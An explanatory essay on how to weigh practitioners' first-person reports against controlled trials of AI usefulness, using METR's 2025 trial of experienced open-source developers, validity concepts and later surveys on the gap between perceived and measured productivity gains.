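# Weighing first-person experience against controlled studies of AI capability and usefulness

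## What does a trial measure, and what does a practitioner know?

People who work with AI tools every day often report that the tools make them much faster or better at their jobs. Researchers who test the same claim in controlled studies sometimes find a smaller gain, no gain, or a loss. In the best-known case, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial run by the AI evaluation organisation METR, experienced programmers felt faster with AI but worked more slowly. People doing the work can sometimes explain what the researchers missed. Trials and skilled users' reports are mostly evidence about different things, so it helps to work out what each can show before asking who is right.

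### What randomisation does

Suppose a translation agency wants to know whether an AI assistant saves its translators time. It could let them use the assistant as they please and compare the results. Documents done with the assistant take 45 minutes on average, say, and the others take 65. The gap of twenty minutes proves little, because the translators may have opened the assistant mainly for easy documents, or the quicker translators may like it more. This is a selection effect, and it enters the comparison like this:

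*observed gap = average effect of the assistant + gap that would have existed anyway*

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for researchers who run trials of AI on people, defines a treatment effect as the difference between what happened to someone (or to some document) under the treatment and what would have happened without it. Nobody can directly observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual. For example, a translator who has translated a document with an AI assistant cannot come to it fresh and translate it again without one.

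A randomised controlled trial (RCT) avoids this problem by assigning people or tasks to the treatment at random. Suppose the agency flips a coin for each of 200 documents. Easy documents are then equally likely to end up in either group, and so are documents that go to fast translators. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) write in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of their textbook on experiments, that randomly formed groups "differ only by chance". The unwanted term in the equation is therefore zero on average, and its size tends to shrink as the number of documents grows.

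Say the documents now take an average of 60 minutes without the assistant and 54 with it, a saving of six minutes. Suppose half are contracts, which fell from 70 minutes to 52, and half are marketing copy, which rose from 50 to 56. The average saving is still six minutes, although contracts took 18 minutes less and marketing copy took 6 minutes more. A translator who handles only contracts could therefore report three times the average saving without contradicting the trial. Researchers still report the average first because it is the comparison that random assignment supports for the whole sample. They can also look at subgroups, but according to the *Principles and Guidelines*, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to test the main effect.

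The six-minute saving is also the effect of *offering* the assistant, whether or not anyone opened it, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect. If the translators had opened the assistant for only half the documents where it was offered, and the offer alone had changed nothing, the average saving where they did use it would have been twelve minutes. An employer deciding whether to buy licences needs the six-minute figure, but someone who uses the tool on every job may care more about the twelve-minute one.

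Chance also affects the measured saving. With 100 documents in each pile, and times that typically differ from their average by about 18 minutes, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × 18 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about five minutes either way. The agency would report a saving of six minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 11. Four times as many documents would halve the margin.

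*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes such an interval as the range of effect sizes more compatible with the data than those outside it, provided that every assumption behind the calculation holds. If researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid studies, about 95% of them would contain the true effect, but this doesn't mean that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The interval also doesn't refute the values outside it. An interval that includes zero leaves the direction of the effect open and doesn't show that there is no effect. If the agency repeated its trial exactly, under ideal conditions, the new estimate would have only an 83% chance of landing inside the old interval.

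In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results, and found misreadings in every group. In one of those studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference.

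The interval describes the average saving, so one person's saving of 20 minutes can fall outside it without contradicting the trial. Its width accounts only for chance in who was assigned to each group, not for errors such as a faulty stopwatch or timing the wrong thing.

### The three parts of an account

Suppose one of the translators hears the result and objects that the assistant saves her 15 minutes on every job. She says the draft comes back in seconds, and she then corrects the terminology, which is usually wrong for the agency's older clients. She adds that nobody in the office would use it on marketing copy unless told to.

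This is a first-person account, meaning a report from someone's own use of a tool or work in a field. It has three parts. The quarter of an hour is the *outcome estimate*, which is how large she thinks the effect was. The quick draft and the slow corrections are the *process report*, which describes what happened and why. Her remark about marketing copy is *knowledge of the setting*, which covers who uses the tool, for what, and how.

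Only the outcome estimate depends on the missing counterfactual. To know that she saved fifteen minutes, she would have to know how long the same document would have taken her without help, which neither she nor the researchers have seen. She estimates that time from memory, or from other documents that differed in ways she may not have noticed. The agency needed to assign 200 documents by coin flip to estimate the time saved to within five minutes, while she hasn't randomized her documents and probably hasn't timed them.

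Her description of her own process is more reliable than her estimate of the effect, since she was there when she corrected the terminology. From sharing an office with her colleagues, she also knows what they do with marketing copy, which no record of minutes per document contains. A person can therefore be badly wrong about the size of an effect and right about nearly everything else. An error in her estimate doesn't discredit the rest of her account, but the rest can also sound plausible without supporting the estimate.

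Process reports can still be wrong. A practitioner who says "I spent time fixing terminology" is reporting an observation, but if she adds "that is why the trial found so little", she is making a causal claim, which can be wrong like any other. A coherent story proves little by itself, since successful swindlers tell them too, as Shadish and colleagues remark. People also shade what they report. The *Principles and Guidelines* warn that some participants overstate their satisfaction with AI to seem up to date, while others understate how much they use it for fear of looking dependent.

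The same document nevertheless recommends that researchers gather this kind of evidence during their trials, through screen recordings, chat logs, interviews and having participants think aloud as they work, because, it says, knowing how an effect came about is essential for generalizing a result to another tool, task or group of people.

### Four places where a conclusion can fail

Four separate inferences connect the agency's figures to a conclusion such as "this assistant would save our translators time." Shadish and colleagues have a name for the soundness of each, and the *Principles and Guidelines* adapt their scheme to trials of AI.

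| Type of validity | Question | What a doubtful translator might say |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion validity | Is there a difference, how large is it, and how certain is that? | "Two hundred documents is nothing. You got an odd batch." |
| Internal validity | Did the assistant cause the difference, for these people and tasks? | "Half of us had a chatbot open on our phones for the no-AI documents." |
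| Construct validity | Is the thing measured the thing one cares about? | "You timed us. Nobody checked whether the translations were any better." |
| External validity | Does the result hold for other people, tasks, tools or times? | "That was last year's model, and we'd had it for a week." |

The conclusion follows if the difference is real, the assistant caused it, minutes are what matters, and the result carries over to the case in hand. Someone who still rejects it is either disputing one of these four claims or has not yet given a reason. Which claim is in dispute can depend on how the researchers word their findings. The complaint "We'd had it for a week" concerns external validity if they generalise to seasoned users, but construct validity if they mislabelled people with a week's experience as "proficient". The guidelines add a fifth principle, transparency, which is different in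 kind because outsiders cannot check the other four when researchers withhold their data or the version of the model.

Shadish and colleagues argue that validity is a property of inferences and that no method guarantees it, not even a randomised experiment. Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another, so each kind of objection needs its own kind of reply. Some design choices strengthen one kind but weaken another. For example, recruiting varied participants makes a result easier to generalise but adds noise.

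The complaint about an odd batch is about chance. It can be answered by the width of the interval or by more data, but hardly at all by a practitioner's account. A trial with thirty people in each group will usually miss a moderate effect and will tend to exaggerate any it detects. For new claims about AI, the *Principles and Guidelines* call for a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect and every other assumption held.)

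More documents would not solve the problem with the phones. Random assignment distributed the documents fairly, but it did not control what happened afterwards. People in the comparison group may use AI when they should not, work harder out of rivalry, or slacken because they feel left out. Participants may also drop out, and a vendor may update the model halfway through. For any such threat, Shadish and colleagues ask how it would apply in this case, whether there is evidence that it is plausible and not merely possible, and whether it pushes in the same direction as the observed effect. Their example is a US nutrition programme for pregnant women on low incomes. A critic might credit the better outcomes among eligible women to another benefit, such as food stamps. That explanation passes all three tests, because the two schemes had similar eligibility rules and better nutrition from either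 could help a pregnancy.

If participants used forbidden chatbots on their phones, this would have narrowed the gap between the two conditions. Logs or a frank account of how participants worked could settle whether anyone did. Such use could make a real saving look smaller than it was, but it could not by itself turn a real saving into a measured loss, so the objection may be true and still not explain the result.

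Problems with construct validity are harder to notice because a trial can be well run and still use the wrong measure. The *Principles and Guidelines* call a correctly identified effect on a badly chosen measure "a credible answer to the wrong question". AI makes this more likely because it can change the task. A translator who starts with an instant draft, for example, does more editing than translating. Timing the work again would only confirm the six-minute result, so researchers need a second measure, such as grades from editors who don't know which group each translation came from. People who do the work often know what the original measure left out.

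Whether a result will hold in other settings is usually the hardest thing to settle by reasoning alone, but researchers can test it. *4.4.1 Validity*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes an example. An experiment with about 300 homes in California had found that people used less electricity after learning how their consumption compared with their neighbours'. The company Opower and its research partners then ran randomised trials of a similar report with 600,000 households at 10 sites, and later with eight million more at 101 sites. Consumption fell consistently, so a sceptic would have been wrong to doubt that the finding would hold outside California. Doubts about the size of the effect would have been reasonable, since it was smaller at the sites that joined later, possibly because the utilities with the greenest customers had signed up first.

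AI makes most of this harder. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials ("uplift" is the improvement in a person's performance that comes from access to AI). As the *Principles and Guidelines* summarise the interviews, models change quickly, people's starting skills with AI shift and vary, and real workplaces are hard to seal off, all of which strains internal, external and construct validity. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it implies that the effect is an improvement.

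### Rankings and motives

An evidence hierarchy ranks study types, with trials near the top and expert opinion near the bottom. Mechanistic reasoning, which means inferring an effect from knowledge of the steps that would produce it, ranks close to expert opinion. Such a hierarchy places the agency's trial above the translator's account before anyone has looked closely at either, and critics in medicine have long disputed whether it should.

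Motivated reasoning is judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Almost every trial can be criticized on at least one of the four counts, so a person who dislikes a result can nearly always find a flaw in it, and a person who likes the result can overlook the same flaw. But an objection can be true even when the person raising it has a motive. The translator may badly want the assistant to be worth fifteen minutes a job, but that has no bearing on whether her colleagues had chatbots open on their phones.

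## What did the 2025 trial of AI coding tools find?

Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on their own projects, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. This result applies to the tools of that time, which have changed a great deal since, and METR (2026) saw some signs of a speedup in a follow-up experiment with newer tools.

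### How the measurement worked

Earlier studies had mostly found productivity gains, including speedups of 21% and 56% on artificial coding tasks. Other studies measured the output of real work, such as lines of code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR's Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues point out that AI can inflate such counts without anyone getting more done, since code can become wordier. They therefore defined the tasks in advance and measured how long each one took.

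On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and contained over a million lines of code. Most projects had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and decided against a bonus for each finished task, because a bonus might have tempted them to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. Nearly all the developers had used tools like ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor, so METR gave everyone a short training session.

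Each task then went through five steps:

1. The developer listed real work waiting to be done, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add, and tried to break up anything longer than two hours.
2. The developer estimated how long the task would take with AI and how long without it.
3. METR assigned the task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed" with a simulated coin flip.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and could take the assigned tasks in any order. "Allowed" meant any AI tool or none. "Disallowed" ruled out generative AI but not search engines.
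5. The developer submitted the result, usually for a colleague to review, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported the working time before and after the review.

Since the developers defined and estimated their tasks before the coin flip, they could not pick easier tasks for one condition. METR also checked recordings to see whether developers followed the rules. In the tasks it checked, developers used AI in about 84% of those where it was allowed and in 3 of the 54 where it was banned.

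### From minutes to a percentage

The simplest analysis divides the average time with AI by the average time without it. By that measure the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer. But the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in that group. Before they knew the assignment, the developers had estimated that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the rest. A difference of that size easily arises by chance, but it makes AI look worse than it was. The researchers corrected for it with a log-linear model:

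*log(T) = α + β × AI + δ × log(E) + ε*

Here *T* is the time a task took and *E* is the developer's estimate of the time without AI. *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *ε* covers everything else that affected the time. The coefficient *δ* describes how closely actual times followed the estimates, and *β* is the difference between the two conditions for tasks with the same estimate. In this logarithmic model, allowing AI multiplies a task's time by *e^β* instead of adding a fixed number of minutes, which suits tasks that ranged from minutes to hours.

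A 19% increase in completion time corresponds to a *β* of about 0.174. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.155 on either side, which converts to between 2% and 39% longer. The developers' time estimates did not have to be accurate for the analysis to work, as long as harder tasks got longer estimates. For example, always guessing half the true time would do no harm. In practice, the estimates tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6.

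Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, a blog post about the trial's statistics, objects that the model assumes the same multiplier for everyone. But random assignment still allows *β* to estimate an average when the effect varies. Recht's other main objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the developers chose the order of their tasks after they knew which ones allowed AI, and fatigue or practice could carry over from one task to the next. If they did the AI-disallowed tasks when they were fresh, those tasks would have gone faster for reasons unrelated to the tools. No developer reported doing this, but METR could not see their whole working days and doesn't rule it out.

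The interval also warrants some caution because 246 tasks from 16 people provide less information than 246 tasks from 246 people. METR recalculated it in several ways that allow for this. Most gave similar results, but one gave a somewhat wider interval. The lower end is 2%, so a slightly wider interval could include zero. The interval also does not describe experienced developers in general, because METR did not choose these 16 at random from a larger group. Recht asked METR to release the data. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) links to the data and code, and to an economist's replication of the statistics.

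### What people expected and what happened

METR also gave 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts a detailed description of the study and offered them money for accurate forecasts.

| Source of the figure | Change in task time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
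| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (interval: 2% to 39% more) |

For work that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and afterwards believed they had needed 80. The measured time was 119 minutes. The forecast combines separate guesses for every task, while the later estimate comes from one exit-survey question about the whole study. Like the translator's fifteen minutes, that later figure is an estimate of an outcome.

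Results varied widely around the average. METR estimated that three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, although the individual figures are rough because each developer did about 15 tasks. The slowdown was smaller on tasks where developers had forecast a larger gain, and it disappeared in the top third of tasks by forecast gain. So developers had some idea of where AI would help more, even though they were wrong about whether it helped overall. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis, put the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%, and described the data as compatible with both large speedups and large slowdowns.

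### Where the time went

METR paid people to watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what the developers were doing, to within about ten seconds. After discarding faulty recordings and those that disagreed with the reported times, METR analysed 74 tasks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI produced and 4% waiting for it, plus some time writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so they spent part of their reviewing time on code they threw away.

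These proportions may not hold for the whole trial, because the labellers started with the shorter recordings. In *Not So Fast*, a commentary written with early access to the study, Newman (2025) reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the breakdown.

In a smaller test, METR (2025) gave 18 tasks from two of the same projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an AI agent, without human help. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then examined 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to add to the project as written. Four had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

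This helps explain how a model could do well on automatically scored benchmarks and still be of little use to these developers, but it doesn't fully explain a slowdown. METR guessed that the 15 drafts would take 42 minutes each to repair, while the tasks had taken the human developers 1.3 hours on average. If those guesses were right, starting from a draft could still have saved time. But METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them were not the projects' maintainers.

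### Possible causes

The researchers considered 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown and sorted them by the evidence for each.

| METR's judgement | Factors |
|---|---|
| Likely to contribute (5) | Over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten project knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; untypical tasks; AI expanding the scope of tasks; order of tasks; which developers agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; poor first versions that needed rework; below-average skill with AI tools; waiting for AI output; failure to get the best out of the models |
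| Unlikely to contribute (6) | Unfamiliar editor; cheating or underuse of AI; unfinished tasks; unreliable time measure; choice of statistical method; outdated models |

Over-optimism is on the list because the developers were free to ignore the AI. They would presumably have stopped using it if they had noticed it slowing them down, so one possible explanation for the persistent slowdown is that they didn't notice. The evidence on familiarity comes from ratings the developers gave before the random assignment. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best, where it had less to add.

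Some of the factors whose effects are unclear could change how to interpret the 19% slowdown. On AI-allowed tasks, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of estimated work. If they were doing more thorough work, the extra time might have been worthwhile. But the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed less than the others. AI may also have made the work easier. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests that they benefited from it, even if it didn't make them faster.

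Some of the trial's comparisons rest on very little data, including the one on skill with Cursor. Up to 50 hours of experience with the tool made no clear difference. The only developer thought to have more than 50 hours worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the others needed more practice. Then a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding their tasks brought the estimated speedup for the experienced group to roughly zero.

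METR has stronger grounds for rejecting the last six factors. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI, and those who finished every task they had committed to were 21% slower. But the researchers call their analysis of the factors speculative, because the trial was too small to test each explanation separately.

### What follows from the lack of blinding

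In a drug trial, researchers can give the comparison group a dummy pill so that nobody knows who is getting the real one. This is called blinding, and it keeps people's expectations from affecting the result. There is no dummy version of a coding assistant, so the developers in METR's trial always knew whether they were allowed to use AI.

Developers might therefore have worked harder without AI, to prove they could beat it. Newman argues that this rivalry would have faded as the novelty wore off, and no such fading appeared in the data. That evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the check would miss a steady extra effort. Developers might also have used AI more than they normally would. By Newman's count, developers who said they had used it as normal account for only 70 of the 246 tasks. The rest came from developers who were experimenting with it or using it as much as possible.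 AI slowed the "normal" users less, but it didn't speed them up.

The developers' expectations could also have biased the times they reported, but they expected AI to help, so any bias would probably have made it look better. As a check, METR calculated the slowdown from the length of the screen recordings and got 25%, compared with 24% from the reported times on the same tasks.

Like the translation agency's trial, this one measured the effect of offering AI, in this case to developers who had high hopes for it. The lack of blinding matters less to an employer buying licences, since its employees would also know what they are using. The result is less informative about what the same tools could do for someone who knew when not to use them.

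### The limits METR stated, and its choice of headline

The researchers say their evidence does not show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, or people in other fields. They also leave open whether better models, better use of the existing ones or much more practice would produce a speedup in the same setting. Two likely causes of the slowdown, familiarity with the code and project size, don't apply to a programmer starting a small new project or working on unfamiliar code, and the researchers say their results are consistent with large speedups in those cases. METR's *Progress Report* calls the finding a "snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities".

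METR expected many people to see only the main chart, so the chart's title mattered. In an August 2025 post on how it had communicated the result, METR explains that it considered emphasizing either that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up or that AI slows them down. It thought the first message was much more robust. The interval for the measured effect comes within two percentage points of zero but stays 22 points away from the developers' estimate of a 20% saving. If AI had made no difference, or had even saved them 10%, they would still have been too optimistic. METR also thought the misjudgement was more likely than the slowdown to recur with other tools and ways of working, though a sample of 16 developers is too small to provide much evidence on that.

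METR put the slowdown in the title anyway. Many of its staff believed that AI was advancing quickly, and METR had recently published research in which AI systems completed tasks that take people an hour or two. Playing down a result that fit poorly with those views would have misled readers if the views were wrong. METR was also confident that it had measured the effect correctly for these developers and tasks, and it felt that "overestimate" alone did not convey that the developers had lost time. So it kept "slows down" and used the rest of the title and subtitle to say how experienced the developers were, how large their projects were, and how few people had taken part.

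## How well can people judge what AI does for them?

The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had cut their task times by 20%, when it had lengthened them by 19%. The difference between the believed and measured effects is the *perception gap*. To estimate the time saved, the developers had to subtract the time they took with AI from an unaided time they never observed, and a small error in the unaided time can cause a large error in the result. If a job takes 95 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it, someone who guesses 110 for the unaided time is only 10% off but estimates a saving of 15 minutes instead of 5.

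To estimate how much time AI saves them, people have to imagine how long the work would take unaided. In an experiment that separated the two durations, they predicted the unaided time fairly accurately but underestimated the time with AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group to predict how long 24 small tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and randomly assigned a second group to do the tasks one way or the other. The tasks included adding 27 and 56 and naming five Olympic medallists. People predicted 99 seconds per task for working alone, and the actual time was 94. With the chatbot they predicted 43 seconds, and the actual time was 86. They expected to save 56 seconds, but the real saving was 7.5 seconds, small enough to be due to chance. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average, longer than people had predicted for the whole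 task. They seem to have overlooked the time needed to write the prompt and read the answer. They expected help from another person to save only 11 seconds.

These were forecasts about tasks that took a few minutes, whereas the developers were looking back on many hours of skilled work, so the developers may have erred for a different reason. In the experiment, experience with AI did not correct the error. People who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. They were also more likely to think AI was faster, although it was 10 seconds slower on easy tasks.

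### Where the error might come from

METR's list of 21 factors is about why AI slowed the developers down, and does little to explain why they didn't notice. There are several possible explanations, some better supported than others.

People may judge how long a task took by how much effort it felt like. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment in which 1,237 people did similar tasks with or without AI. Completion times did not differ overall, but people with AI rated the work as less effortful, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Effort and time were only weakly correlated (0.26). AI can therefore make work feel easier without making it faster, as this explanation requires. That people then mistake lower effort for shorter time is still a guess, because those who predicted the times had not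 done the tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, one developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference.

Unnoticed waiting can explain only a little of the gap. On a job that took the developers 119 minutes but that they believed had taken 80, overlooking all the waiting would explain about 5 minutes of the 39-minute difference. Overlooking all the time they spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output would explain another 11. Some waiting may have been counted as idle time, since one developer said he went on Twitter while the model worked, and people do not always return as soon as the answer is ready. Newer tools make time harder to judge. In the follow-up experiment that began in August 2025, some developers told METR that they worked on something unrelated while an AI agent was busy,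 and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken them.

Many people who like an AI tool report saving little time with it, which suggests that enjoyment does not strongly inflate their estimates. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with it, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied though they reported saving only half an hour, and more than 100 reported saving at least two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. Engineers can evidently distinguish liking a tool from saving time with it when a survey asks about both. Enjoyment may still have a milder influence on the estimates, since these savings are also self-reported.

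None of these studies tests whether people remember AI's successes better than its failures, but it is plausible, because each developer had to sum up about 15 tasks from memory in a single figure. Developers described one task on which AI saved an estimated three hours and another on which it wasted at least an hour. But someone could also remember every task correctly and still get the total wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, concludes that the data are consistent with AI having helped on most tasks or on almost none. Suppose AI saved a developer ten minutes on each of eight tasks but added an hour and a half to each of two others. The developer would be right that AI usually helped, but wrong to conclude that it saved time overall.

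People may also count work they would never have done without AI. This can explain little of the gap in METR's trial, because the developers listed their tasks before the coin flips. It matters much more for everyday claims, where nobody fixes the tasks in advance.

### Self-reports beside logs

Few studies compare people's reports with a record of what they did. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, following 79 clinicians in Hawaii before and after they began using software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The share who reported spending eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 32% to 8%. According to the record system's logs, after-hours work among the heaviest users fell from 27.5 to 23.9 minutes a day. That drop, about 18 minutes over a five-day week, could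 be due to chance.

The comparison is rough because the survey covers all 79 clinicians and the logs only the 45 heaviest users, though those users presumably saved the most time. The logs also count weekday work as after-hours only before 7 a.m. or after 5.30 p.m., so they exclude notes a doctor writes between four and five after seeing the last patient. The clinicians were right that the software saved time, since the heaviest users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes overall. The clinicians' average rating of how rushed they felt also fell, from 14.6 to 6.1 on a 20-point scale. Felt pressure fell a lot and logged hours only a little, which is consistent with people judging time by effort, but the study had no comparison group and so cannot show that they did.

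In programming, developers' self-reports and editor logs often measure different things. *Evolving with AI* (2026) combines a survey of developers with records from their code editors. In the survey, 82% said AI had raised their productivity and 57% said it had reduced their coding time. In the logs, the amount that AI users typed grew by 587 characters a month, against 75 for non-users. Typing more doesn't mean spending less time coding or necessarily being more productive, so the logs can neither confirm nor refute the survey answers. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, points out that positively framed survey questions can also hide losses. A developer who disagrees with "AI makes me more productive" may mean that it makes no difference or that it makes things worse.

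### Which parts of an account experience can train

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes when experience makes a person's judgement trustworthy. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person needs the chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. Stock traders don't meet the first, because any reliable public cue would already be reflected in the price.

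Most professionals meet the conditions for reliable judgment in some parts of their work and not in others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. A programmer's account of AI is similarly reliable about some things and not others.

| What the programmer says | What they can check it against |
|---|---|
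| "The code it wrote doesn't run." | The computer, within minutes |
| "It ignores our project's conventions." | Reviewers' comments on the submitted code |
| "I spent the afternoon cleaning up after it." | Memory, or a recording if there is one |
| "It's good at tests and bad at large rewrites." | Many attempts, until the model changes |
| "It makes me 20% faster." | Nothing, unless they also time similar work without AI |

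The outcome estimate in the last row fails the feedback condition, even for a programmer with many years of experience. Regularity is doubtful too, because what someone learned about one model can stop applying when a new one replaces it. Practice may even entrench a mistake. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A programmer who is sure that AI helps will use it for everything and so never see how long the work takes without it.

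The judgments in the other rows are more reliable, though people may not be able to explain them. The nurses could not at first say how they recognised the infections, and researchers found out only by going through particular cases with them. A programmer may likewise know what went wrong without knowing why. How sure the programmer sounds is a poor guide to whether they are right, since according to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the pieces of a story fit together, not on how good the pieces are.

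### Faster work and more valuable work

Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken thirty by hand. She has worked thirty times as fast. But if she would not have made the chart without AI, she has not gained 29 hours' worth of value. Her *speed gain* is how much faster she does a given set of tasks, and her *value gain* is how much more her whole output is worth.

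METR (2026) works through an example in a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks. An engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing four documents and the other half making four code changes. AI then halves the time for a code change and does nothing for documents. The engineer keeps dividing the day equally and now finishes four documents and eight code changes. There are three ways to express the gain:

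- The old day's work used to take eight hours and now takes six, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, a gain of 50%.
- If *value = √(documents × code changes)*, the day's value rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The 33% is too low because it leaves out the benefit of shifting towards work that AI has made faster. The 50% is too high because it values the extra code changes at the time they would have taken without AI, which the engineer had not thought worth spending. The gap between the figures widens as AI's help becomes more uneven across tasks. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the three figures become 67%, 200% and 124%. People who say how much faster AI makes them are usually thinking of today's tasks, so their answers will tend to exceed the value gain. METR calls the extreme cases "Cadillac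 tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them so much quicker to do.

Work that people would not have done without AI can make up much of what they do. METR (2026) analysed how seven of its own staff used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. One of them judged that such work made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time in a small sample. However, the order of the three figures depends on people having an accurate idea of where AI helps when they divide their time. The perception gap is a reason to doubt that they do, and METR accepts that the order can reverse in practice.

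### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and asked about speed and value separately. The median reported speed gain was 3x. To measure value, METR asked how many months last month's work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. The median value gain ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. Reported speed gains exceeded value gains, as METR had predicted, but by less than it expected.

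The sample is far from random, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR also checked the answers for consistency and removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for having too many oddities, such as an impossible total of working hours, or answers about value and speed that pointed in opposite directions. The remaining respondents' answers about value correlated moderately with each other, but the months question and the fraction question should have given nearly the same result and didn't. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which fits a large gain. However, METR had a language model estimate the salaries and considers this weak evidence.

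Checks like these can expose careless answers, but a consistent belief can still be false. Respondents recalled a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025. That is close to what the developers in METR's trial believed in the same period, though the trial measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its answer could be right, but matching an earlier self-report doesn't show that it is.

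METR looked closely at the seven people who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains, at least as far as outsiders could see. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not fit its sense of what AI agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two. The check therefore found no clear case of a tenfold gain in value, but it relied on METR's own judgement of other people's work, and seven extreme answers are weak evidence about the median.

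METR's own employees gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group. They know about the perception gap, and may have corrected their estimates towards the truth. They may also have corrected too far. Or their gains may really be smaller, because they do different work or have less freedom to move towards tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Its analysis of Claude Code use doesn't settle the matter. Several staff members estimated how many times faster they had been on particular days, and all gave lower figures than a language model derived from records of their sessions. But the model probably overestimated, for instance by counting some abandoned attempts as successes, so the staff's estimates could have been accurate or too low.

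### Ranking tasks

People may be better at judging which tasks AI helps with most than how much it helps. If someone is equally over-optimistic about every task, their estimates will all be too high but will still rank the tasks correctly. The 2025 trial fits this, since AI slowed developers less on tasks where they had predicted larger time savings.

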